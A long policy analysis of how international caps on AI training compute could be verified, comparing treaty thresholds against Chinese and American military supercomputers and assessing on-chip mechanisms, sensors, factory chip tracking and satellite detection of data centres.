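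At declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, power and network measurements, and the operator's account of the jobs it runs. If the technical body still could not rule out banned training, the operator would have to switch the hardware off and let inspectors confirm that it stayed off. This may be the hardest clause in the draft to accept for a computer used to maintain nuclear warheads.

The draft allows sensitive facilities, including military sites, to have more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues accept that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, since many of their computers have nothing to do with AI. They still insist on some way to verify this, and they warn that other members could see different standards as unfair. They leave the details of the lighter procedure to later negotiation,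 so it is hard to tell whether it would satisfy either side.

A government can request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site if it has credible information about a violation. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. In the meantime, officials from another member state may search people and vehicles that leave the site. The host and the requesting state must both approve the team, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

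But the council has to authorise each inspection by consensus, and the United States and China both sit on it, so either could veto an inspection of its own military base. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. As drafted, the challenge procedure would work against smaller members but not against the two countries with the most computing power. The draft does let both countries rely on their own intelligence, and as a last resort it authorises sabotage or military strikes on hardware used for banned work. A strike on an army's computer centre would carry a much greater risk of war than one on a commercial data centre.

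### The other proposals

Three further proposals have caps that can be compared with the MIRI draft. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a similar case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "pause button" that would combine limits built into chips with chip tracking and export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, collected the thresholds:

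| Proposal | Training ban (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring for training (FLOP) | Speed ban (FLOP/s) | Licence or monitoring for speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | none | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

Some of these entries simplify the originals. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a threshold that regulatory proposals often cite for closer scrutiny of a run, which is weaker than a ban. Aguirre's limits apply to AI models rather than machines, so a computer that never runs AI is outside his rules. His total for a model's output includes the computing used to train the model, prepare the data and produce the answer, according to the technical appendix to Keep the Future Human. His speed limit applies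 to how fast a model runs. A model on a single machine cannot run faster than the machine's peak, so it can breach the limit only if that peak exceeds it.

### The machines against the caps

The next table compares the machines' estimated FP16 peaks with the two sets of speed thresholds. It also gives the shortest time each machine would need to reach the training caps, based on sustained speeds from published tests. For Tianhe Xingyi, this assumes that the Beihang result scales up perfectly.

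| Machine | FP16 peak (FLOP/s) | Licence at 10¹⁷, ban at 10¹⁹ | Licence at 10¹⁸, ban at 10²⁰ | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe Xingyi, 160,000 chips | 1.04 × 10¹⁹ | Just over the ban | Licence | 4 days | 11 years |
| Tianhe Xingyi, 15,500 chips | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | Licence | On the line | 6 weeks | Over a century |
| OceanLight | 5.9 × 10¹⁸ | Licence | Licence | 12 days | 32 years |
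| LineShine | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | Over the ban | Licence | 8 days | 21 years |

A training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would not constrain any of these machines in practice. It would also allow most current frontier development, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The MIRI cap is low enough to constrain these machines, because every one in the table could exceed it within weeks.

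Several of the machines have speeds close to the ban's threshold of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The largest estimate for Tianhe Xingyi exceeds it by 4%, but that assumes the chips run at 1.8 gigahertz. At NUDT's rating of 1.2 gigahertz, the peak would be about 6.9 × 10¹⁸, and the machine would need only a licence. It would also escape the ban if inspectors counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation, as in the Beihang papers. The operator could also get below the threshold by splitting the machine into two separate networks.

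The same ban would apply to American government computers. El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier all scored above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP, so their FP16 peaks must be higher. If a speed ban applied to every large computer, the United States would have to shrink El Capitan, which it uses for nuclear warhead work, or negotiate an exception, and China would presumably ask for a similar one.

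### Which chips count

All these limits depend on which hardware the drafters include. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators, leaving out general-purpose processors (CPUs), and say further research should establish whether CPUs can be used to break an agreement. Chinese supercomputers already provide some evidence that they can. LineShine, which contains only CPUs, has run training for an 11.5-billion-parameter model. Two hybrid chips, the MT-3000 and the Sunway SW26010-Pro, have also run training for language models.

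The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* reports advice to exclude "non-AI compute" and small systems, to limit the burden on ordinary users. Excluding non-AI compute would be sensible if it were easy to distinguish from AI compute, but it isn't. A government that wanted to exempt a Tianhe could describe it, with some justification, as a machine for scientific simulation.

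Scher and colleagues try to avoid the problem by measuring speed. They acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and their definition of an AI chip can include hardware designed for something else. A cluster is covered if it is above the limit and its owner could configure it to train or run AI. They list "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster.

The limit has two parts, speed and memory. The table shows how many of each Chinese chip it would take to exceed them.

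| Chip | Speed compared with an H100 | Chips needed to exceed the speed limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-3000 | 6.6% | 245 | 11 |
| SW26010-Pro | 5.6% | 287 | 14 |
| LX2 | 24% | 66 | 41, or 5 with its slower memory |

NUDT's standard cabinet holds 256 MT-3000s, which puts it just over the speed limit at a clock speed of 1.8 gigahertz and well under it at 1.2. The memory limit applies to "accelerator memory", which on an H100 means 80 gigabytes of very fast memory. It gives strange results for the Chinese hybrids, which have no separate accelerator and whose memory is mostly far slower. If all of that memory counts, 14 Sunway processors form a covered cluster, although together they have less FP16 speed than one H100. If none of it counts, an operator could have 286 of them without exceeding the speed limit.

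A definition based only on FP16 speed would also miss chips that have no FP16 circuits. TaihuLight's older processor is one example. It could train a model in higher precision, but its official FP16 speed would be zero. Scher and colleagues partly solve this with a second measure, total processing performance (TPP), which American export rules also use:

TPP = 2 × multiply-adds per second (in trillions) × number of bits

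An H100 does about 494.5 trillion FP16 multiply-adds a second, which gives a TPP of 15,824. The factor of two in the TPP formula resolves the counting problem that affects the Beihang figures. The formula also multiplies speed by the number of bits, so high-precision arithmetic counts for more. The LX2 has a TPP of about 3,860 in both FP16 and FP64, so its maker couldn't lower the score by removing the FP16 mode.

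TPP overstates the AI capacity of older scientific machines. TaihuLight equals about 500 H100s by TPP, but its peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is worth at most about 127 H100s for training. The treaty text gives both measures as if they were equivalent, and its drafters would have to choose one.

Speed also doesn't account for memory bandwidth, the MT-3000's main weakness. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider measuring memory traffic, but conclude that it varies too much between programs to trigger a rule and is better suited to follow-up checks. That seems right for these chips, because a regulator who had rated the MT-3000 far below its speed on account of its memory would have been wrong once the Beihang team's training software existed.

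A speed-based definition would therefore close most of the gap, but it would also require monitoring Japan's Fugaku, most recent national research computers, weather services' machines and perhaps a film studio with a hundred powerful graphics cards. Raising the limit to 1,000 H100-equivalents would exempt most of these owners while still covering OceanLight, LineShine and even the smallest version of Tianhe Xingyi. But a machine of that size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month at 40% of its peak speed. The MIRI draft needs a limit near 16 because its training cap is so low, and a looser cap would allow a more practical definition.

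### Tracking new chips

Even if the treaty covered a finished Tianhe, it might not cover the supply of the machine's chips. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to follow every new AI chip from the factory, and suggest recognising these chips by their large, fast memory and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. They would start with the few companies that make this memory and with ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

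The LX2 has both features. The MT-3000 and the Sunway chip use ordinary memory, and the Sunway chip is made with a 14-nanometre process that doesn't need ASML's most advanced machines. The draft lets companies sell chips freely within and between member states if the chips don't count as AI chips. NUDT could therefore order thousands of replacement processors from a Chinese factory, and foreign inspectors might first learn of them when China declared the completed machine.

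This weakens one of Koopmanschap and Barten's more optimistic conclusions, that inspectors could keep control of new chips however low the cap was set. They base it on how few companies can make advanced accelerators, but NUDT and the Sunway designers have learned to do without those companies.

The MIRI draft could affect these designers more directly by restricting research, including the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. If the MT-3000 counts as an AI chip, designing its successor would be restricted. China could reply that NUDT's next processor is for simulation, and the design might not be enough to disprove this. The draft also allows American and Chinese auditors to work inside selected high-risk organisations. NUDT would be an obvious candidate, and so would the American weapons laboratories if China were choosing.

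### Whether to exempt the armed forces

The main argument for covering military computers is that exempting them would move the work to the army. A government that wanted a better model could transfer engineers and accelerators from a company to a military institute and continue legally. China might need to change very little, since NUDT already designs the machines in civilian centres and could take over running one. The known military-run computers are small, but an exemption would also cover any the army bought later. If the Sugon 8000 is as large as advertised, a cluster like it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day.

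An exemption would also undermine trust between the two main members. Scher and colleagues expect each to suspect the other of hiding chips, and they find secret state projects the hardest violations to rule out. Exempt military bases would be the natural place for such a project, and an intelligence agency that found a large data centre on one could not tell whether it broke the agreement.

The first argument against covering armies is that countries might not sign. China refused American officials almost every visit to its imported computers in the 1990s, and it seems unlikely to admit them to NUDT. The United States has just as much to protect at the laboratory that runs El Capitan. The MIRI draft also requires a country that withdraws to remove or disable all its covered clusters. Since every supercomputer is covered, a nuclear power that joined could not leave without giving up the computers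 it uses to maintain its warheads.

Supporters can answer that states have accepted limits on their armed forces before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and a later treaty on strategic weapons led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. But an inspector can count missiles without learning war plans, while checking a cap on training runs requires learning something about what a computer calculates, which is often secret. Nuclear safeguards also offer a precedent for an exemption, since a country without nuclear weapons can withdraw material from inspection for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine's reactor.

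A civilian-only cap could still achieve a lot at first. Even on the largest estimates, Tianhe Xingyi, OceanLight and LineShine are tiny compared with China's total computing power for AI. Most of the expertise is also civilian. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. An army would have to recruit many of them before it could use its exemption well. But a cap would put those people out of work, and the army would be the only employer allowed to hire them for the same job.

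Official proposals in 2026 give little guidance on compute caps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a week in Washington that brought a White House executive order on AI innovation and security, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and a leading developer's policy blueprint. The blueprint proposes national rules based on state laws, a stronger federal centre for testing models, and measures to make society more resilient. None of the three sets a cap on computing power, and it is unclear whether the order or the draft act would apply to the armed forces' own computers. China's planned AI law could include a cap, but officials there have so far talked about securing the supply of computing power.

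There is an intermediate option that would avoid looking at military jobs at all. The treaty could let each army keep unmonitored computers as long as they were too slow to break the training cap within, say, a year. Inspectors would then only have to check the size of the machine. At 40% of peak, the largest permitted speed is:

permitted FP16 peak = training cap ÷ (0.4 × 31.6 million seconds)

| Training cap (FLOP) | Permitted peak (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Machines that would fit |
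|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 7.9 × 10¹⁶ | 80 | Four NUDT cabinets |
| 10²⁵ | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ | 800 | None of the large Chinese machines |
| 10²⁶ | 7.9 × 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | OceanLight |
| 10²⁷ | 7.9 × 10¹⁹ | 80,000 | OceanLight, LineShine, Tianhe Xingyi |

With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, both countries could probably exempt their existing military and weapons-laboratory supercomputers at little risk to the agreement. Under the lower MIRI cap, a military that refused monitoring could keep only a few cabinets, far too few for modern weapons simulation. The MIRI cap would also have to keep falling unless the treaty's ban on AI research held. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a permitted machine would have to shrink to about a ninth of its size within two years.

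## Monitoring built into chips or attached to machines

To enforce any of these caps on training runs, inspectors would have to know what a machine's chips had been doing. The proposed tools are features inside the chip, which only its designer can build in, and devices attached to the machine, which inspectors can install only if the operator lets them into the building.

### Location checks by signal delay

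The simplest on-chip design shows where a chip is. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret number, called a private key, that should never leave the chip.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

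Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip in Kuala Lumpur should respond to a server in the same city within a few milliseconds. If a dealer has moved it to Changsha, about 3,000 km away, the response takes at least 30 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the response, but can't make it seem closer.

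According to Scher and Thiergart, the main weakness is the private key. Someone who extracted it could use a copy in Kuala Lumpur to answer location checks meant for the chip in Changsha. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not NUDT's campus from the civilian supercomputing centre in the same city. The method also cannot show who is using the chip, and that user may be renting it from another country.

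Location checks are closer to routine use than the other on-chip designs. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for them, says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, combines server data with signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in a worldwide count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

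According to Voltgrid News, Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The A100, A800 and H100 chips that Chinese military units have sought for years are all older.

### Licences that expire

A location check needs a network connection, which a military computer may not have, but an expiring licence can work offline. In 2024, James Petrie, a researcher on hardware controls, proposed a version that needs changes only to firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a chip.

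The chip counts how much it has been used, and stops or slows down when it reaches a limit. To continue, the owner has to load a new licence, a small file, signed by a regulator, that allows that particular chip a further amount of use. The owner can carry the file into a closed site on a memory stick. A smuggled chip would stop working once its last licence ran out. The chip must also reject any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, or the owner could install a version without the counter.

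No company is publicly known to sell AI chips that work this way. Fleet Intelligence only collects data and cannot switch a chip off, according to Parameter, a financial news site. Bill Foster, an American congressman who used to design chips as a physicist, plans rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

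### Usage records signed by the chip

Neither of these designs shows what a chip has been doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed one that would in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), and much of the later work on verifying training runs builds on it:

1. At random moments, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory and stores it.
2. The developer keeps a full account of the training run, including the data, the code and intermediate copies of the model.
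3. An inspector reads the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and asks the developer to match each one to a declared run.
4. The inspector repeats short stretches of the run, to check that the declared data and code really lead from one saved copy of the model to the next.

A fingerprint doesn't reveal the parameters, so the model can stay secret at the third step. The fourth needs more access.

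The sample can be small. If a share *f* of the fingerprints comes from a hidden run and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the hidden run produced 10% of the fingerprints, 44 checks give a 99% chance of finding it. If it produced 1%, the same chance requires 459 checks. This works only if the chips keep accurate records.

Baker and colleagues note that AI chips commonly include some of the features this monitoring would need, such as secure boot, which blocks unauthorised firmware, because they are useful for ordinary cybersecurity. They think on-chip records could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. But nobody yet knows how to confirm what code a chip ran when its owner is trying to disguise it, and insecure chips might have to be replaced.

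### Secure modules

In 2025 Petrie and colleagues described a more ambitious design, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A small, separate processor beside the AI chip monitors it, and a sealed enclosure protects both. The processor could save fingerprints, as in Shavit's design, and also enforce rules. For example, it could block a chip from connecting to more than a set number of others, or halt a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP unless inspectors had approved it. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it can destroy the chip.

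The designers want to publish the whole design so that rival governments can examine it and agree on the rules it enforces. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later there is no public sign of a finished module, though the estimate presumably assumed the work would be funded.

### The Chip Security Act and China's questions to Nvidia

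Only location tracking is close to becoming law. Republicans and Democrats introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. The committee's chairman said the country needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

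The Act was still not law in early December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but the final text had not yet appeared.

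The March version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The department could choose location signals, or only periodic inspections. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first. Any stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passed. An earlier draft ruled out features that disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If the final text keeps that clause, the Act will not lead to expiring licences without further legislation.

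The US semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, privately told him "of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Both statements could be partly right, because tracking that catches a commercial smuggler may not stop a state that can extract keys.

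China, as a buyer, has objected to built-in monitoring. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. China published no evidence of a hidden function, but its concern was reasonable, since Congress was considering a bill to require tracking. Compulsory tracking would give Chinese buyers, especially the army, another reason to prefer domestic chips.

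### The designs on three machines

The table applies each design to a military cluster of imported Nvidia chips, a Tianhe built from NUDT's MT-3000, and LineShine.

| Design | Imported Nvidia cluster | Tianhe | LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Newer chips, if online | Adds little, since the site is known | Adds little, since the site is known |
| Expiring licence | Future chips, even offline | Only if NUDT builds it in | Only if the LX2's maker builds it in |
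| Signed records | Future chips, if inspectors can read them | Inspectors must trust NUDT's chip | Inspectors must trust an undisclosed maker's chip |
| Secure module | If fitted before sale, or with the army's consent | Up to 160,000 modules | About 47,000 modules |

An exporter's rules could affect only the Nvidia cluster, and only in part. An army that already has A100s has no reason to install firmware that limits them. If it smuggled in newer chips and kept them offline, they would stop responding to location checks. The March text of the Chip Security Act requires a report to the Commerce Department when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be. The department would then know that some chips were missing and which customer had bought them, but not which base they had gone to or what they were computing. This information could still help the department cut off the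 dealer.

Expiring licences would be more effective against this cluster because they would work even if nobody found it. They would also be the hardest to introduce, because every legitimate foreign customer would be buying a machine that the US government could disable by not renewing its licence.

For the two Chinese machines, China would have to build the features in, and foreign inspectors would have to trust a chip designed by the country they were checking. If NUDT created the private keys, it could keep copies and sign false records on another computer. The two governments could create the keys together at the factory, but the inspectors would also need to know that the chip had no hidden circuit for switching off the record-keeping. They could pick finished chips at random, scan them and compare the circuits with the design files. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved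 problem, and it would also show American specialists how a PLA university's processor works.

LineShine would be slightly easier to monitor because its host is civilian and already admits foreign users. Its LX2 chips use the Arm instruction set, which includes an optional protected mode that could hold usage records, but it is not publicly known whether the LX2 has this mode.

Secure modules would be expensive on these machines because each chip has little AI computing power. An inspectorate would need about 15 modules on a Tianhe to cover as much AI computing power as one module covers on an H100.

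### Sensors, repeated work and seals

Devices outside the chip avoid some of the trust problem, because the two sides can build and examine them together. Koopmanschap and Barten think such measures might cover chips with no security features of their own, but call this an open question. Their confidence that inspectors could control a known site depends partly on leaving out general-purpose processors such as LineShine's.

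**Power sensors** show how hard a machine is working, which helps reveal undeclared computing time. They are much worse at identifying the work. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell jobs apart by their power use if a government were trying to disguise them. It would be easier if inspectors could see the code for a while and learn the power pattern of each kind of job, but a weapons laboratory is unlikely to agree to that.

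**Network taps** copy the data that passes between chips. In a typical training run, copies of the model exchange large updates at regular intervals, while in many simulations each node mainly swaps data from the edges of its region with its neighbours. An operator could obscure this difference with dummy traffic, so Baker and colleagues want to compare the recorded data with the declared job in detail. Engineers would have to develop both the taps and the analysis, and a tap for a Tianhe would have to work with NUDT's own network.

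**Repeating declared work** gives stronger evidence. Inspectors choose short stretches of a training run and repeat them on a small "trusted cluster" that both governments have secured. Repeating 1% of a 10²⁴ FLOP run takes 10²² FLOP, which would take one cabinet of 256 MT-3000s about 25 days at the speed the Beihang team measured.

The trusted cluster would probably have to use the same kind of chip, since the Beihang software is largely written for the MT-3000. Inspectors could take the chips at random from the Tianhe so that NUDT couldn't prepare special ones. They would also have to accept small differences between the original and repeated results, because changing the order of additions changes the rounding. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might design code or data to pass a partial repeat while hiding something else, and they list tests for this among the problems still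 to solve.

**Seals and cameras** are already available. Inspectors could count the cabinets, seal the unused ones and point cameras at the doors to check that no hardware leaves. This would confirm how much computing power the site has and that any part the operator agreed to switch off stays off, but it would not reveal what jobs the rest is running.

Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion until research progresses substantially. Scher and Thiergart say most of the mechanisms they surveyed need years of development. Both groups consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews easier to start, but an army can punish people who talk.

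### When weapons work and AI training share a machine

Most of this research concerns data centres full of AI chips, which normally run AI. Military and weapons-laboratory supercomputers normally run simulations, and much of that work is secret. Inspectors can't repeat a warhead calculation without seeing the code. But if they skip every job the operator calls a weapons simulation, the operator can hide an AI training run by labelling it as one.

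Some jobs combine simulation and AI. Han and colleagues' simulation of reactor steel runs a neural network as part of the calculation, and a weapons laboratory could train a similar network on the results of its own simulations. That job would look partly like AI training because it would involve training a network, though the result might be nothing like a general-purpose model.

An alternative to examining the jobs a machine runs is to restrict its hardware. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, for example by letting 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest. A data centre could then still answer users' questions with a finished model, but a large training run would be inefficient. The limit would also make a supercomputer unsuitable for large simulations, which need a fast network.

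Blocking FP16 arithmetic would do less harm to weapons work, since most of it uses FP64. But it wouldn't restrict training much, because the gap between FP16 and higher precision is small on these chips, and Zhou and colleagues have already run training on LineShine in 32-bit arithmetic.

Another option is to allow a fixed amount of secret time. The operator would declare when the machine was doing secret work, and inspectors would assume that all of those hours went into one forbidden training run. Secret work would be acceptable as long as the total stayed below the cap:

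permitted secret time = training cap ÷ assumed training speed

The next table's figures for the Chinese machines are based on an assumed 40% of peak FP16 speed. Those for El Capitan are based on its score on the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP.

| Machine | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁵ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OceanLight | 5 days | 7 weeks | 16 months |
| Tianhe Xingyi, 160,000 chips | 3 days | 4 weeks | 9 months |
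| LineShine | 2.5 days | 3.6 weeks | 8 months |
| El Capitan | 17 hours | 1 week | 10 weeks |

The allowance would have to cover all of a country's secret machines together, because an operator can save a half-trained model and continue training it elsewhere. It also couldn't reset each year unless inspectors knew that nobody had kept the model. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the United States would use up its allowance in less than a day of warhead work on El Capitan. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a laboratory could do a fair amount of secret work, but a machine used mainly to maintain warheads would still reach the cap within months.

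The assumed speed could also be disputed. The BaGuaLu experiment reached only 19% of OceanLight's FP16 peak, and China could argue that inspectors should use that figure, doubling the permitted time. But if they did, an operator with better software than it had published could train twice as much as the inspectors believed. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best speed a given cluster could achieve as an open problem. The estimate is harder to make for these chips than for Nvidia's because few outsiders have programmed them, and the Beihang tests showed how much their speed depends on the software.

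### Counting chips at the factory

If inspectors can't trust a Chinese chip's own records, they could at least count the chips as Chinese factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows each AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation at a monitored site. The system depends on the small number of suppliers behind leading accelerators. TSMC, for example, dominates the most advanced packaging, and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

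Those companies' records would not show how many MT-3000s or Sunway processors exist, so China would have to let inspectors into the factories that make them.

The inspectors would be looking for a small part of a factory's output. If a silicon wafer yields 50 working processors, which is a guess, 160,000 MT-3000s would take 3,200 wafers. A large factory processes tens of thousands a month, so making them might not noticeably reduce its other production. Tracking the masks, the patterned plates that print a design onto the wafer, would probably be more useful. Every chip design needs its own set, and a factory normally records how many wafers it has processed with each set. China could then declare the number of processors without revealing what they calculate.

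Koopmanschap and Barten believe that a secret factory couldn't make leading AI chips today, but a 14-nanometre processor like OceanLight's doesn't need a leading factory. A secret 14-nanometre factory would still be a large and expensive project, so it would probably be easier to secretly make a batch of chips in a declared factory. Tracking new production also wouldn't cover the chips already in the Tianhe and Sunway machines, or any spares the army has stored.

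For now, foreign equipment makers may know more than any regulator about what happens inside these factories, because their engineers repair the machines. The MATCH Act, another bill due to be added to the American defence bill, would require companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted equipment in China. Refusing permission could reduce China's chip production, but it would also remove some of the few outsiders who regularly see where the equipment is and whether it is running.

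## Finding and inspecting military computing sites

Counting chips at the factory would miss those already installed, so inspectors would also have to search for the buildings that hold them. Large computing sites are fairly easy to spot because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors.

### What satellites can see

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, if nobody is hiding them. Smaller sites are much harder to find.

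Cooling explains most of the difference. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they normally serve very big buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A hall for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside it looks out of place. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel.

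The direct evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from a program by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Even with four misses out of four, its true success rate on small sites could be as high as about 50%. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

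Searching a country for a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a picture. If a program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to check. Electricity records could shorten the list, but a foreign government would need the local utility's help to see them. Many factories also draw 10 megawatts around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding it, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

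Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how that research group catalogues AI data centres. Its analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which in China is often inside a building with cables coming out. They then estimate the power that the computers use:

computing power draw = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The figure in a permit document was almost exactly the same. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value about 80% of the time.

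By 3 December 2026, the catalogue covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier figure of 15%. The rapid rise suggests that early coverage was low more because analysts had spent little time on the work than because of limits on what satellites can show.

The catalogue is still a poor guide to Chinese supercomputers. With some exceptions, it includes only sites that opened in 2024 or later, which leaves out OceanLight and Tianhe Xingyi, and it counts only specialised AI chips, which LineShine doesn't have.

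### A Chinese site seen from outside

Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a Chinese site without visiting it. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing the land in October 2023. Analysts judged that the first building was working by June 2025, partly from the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in satellite images. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts. The analysts could also tell that one part of the campus lacked the cooling that AI computing needs.

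The chips could not be seen, so their models, Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, were inferred from other evidence, such as which chips were available at the time. A satellite also cannot show who is using a data centre. Epoch AI says this is often secret even for American commercial sites.

### Less efficient chips need larger sites

The 10-megawatt limit corresponds to 10,000 H100-equivalents only if the site's chips are as efficient as the H100. China's supercomputer chips use far more electricity for the same amount of AI computing, so a site that uses them is easier to spot.

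The largest estimate for Tianhe Xingyi is a good example. The Next Platform calculates from NUDT's published efficiency figure that an MT-3000 draws about 256 watts, and guesses 300 watts with memory. For 160,000 chips:

160,000 × 300 watts = 48 megawatts

NUDT's efficiency figure is based on a clock speed of 1.2 gigahertz. At that speed, the machine's peak FP16 performance would equal that of about 7,000 H100s, which would need only about 7 megawatts. At the Beihang team's higher clock speed, the machine would match about 10,500 H100s but draw more power.

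The next table applies the same reasoning to a site of exactly 10 megawatts. The training times assume 40% of peak speed.

| Hardware | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents at 10 MW | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 10,000 | 4 weeks |
| Huawei chips at Horinger | 2.1 | 4,800 | 2 months |
| LX2 chips in LineShine | 3.8 | 2,600 | 16 weeks |
| MT-3000 | 6.9 | 1,500 | 6 to 7 months |

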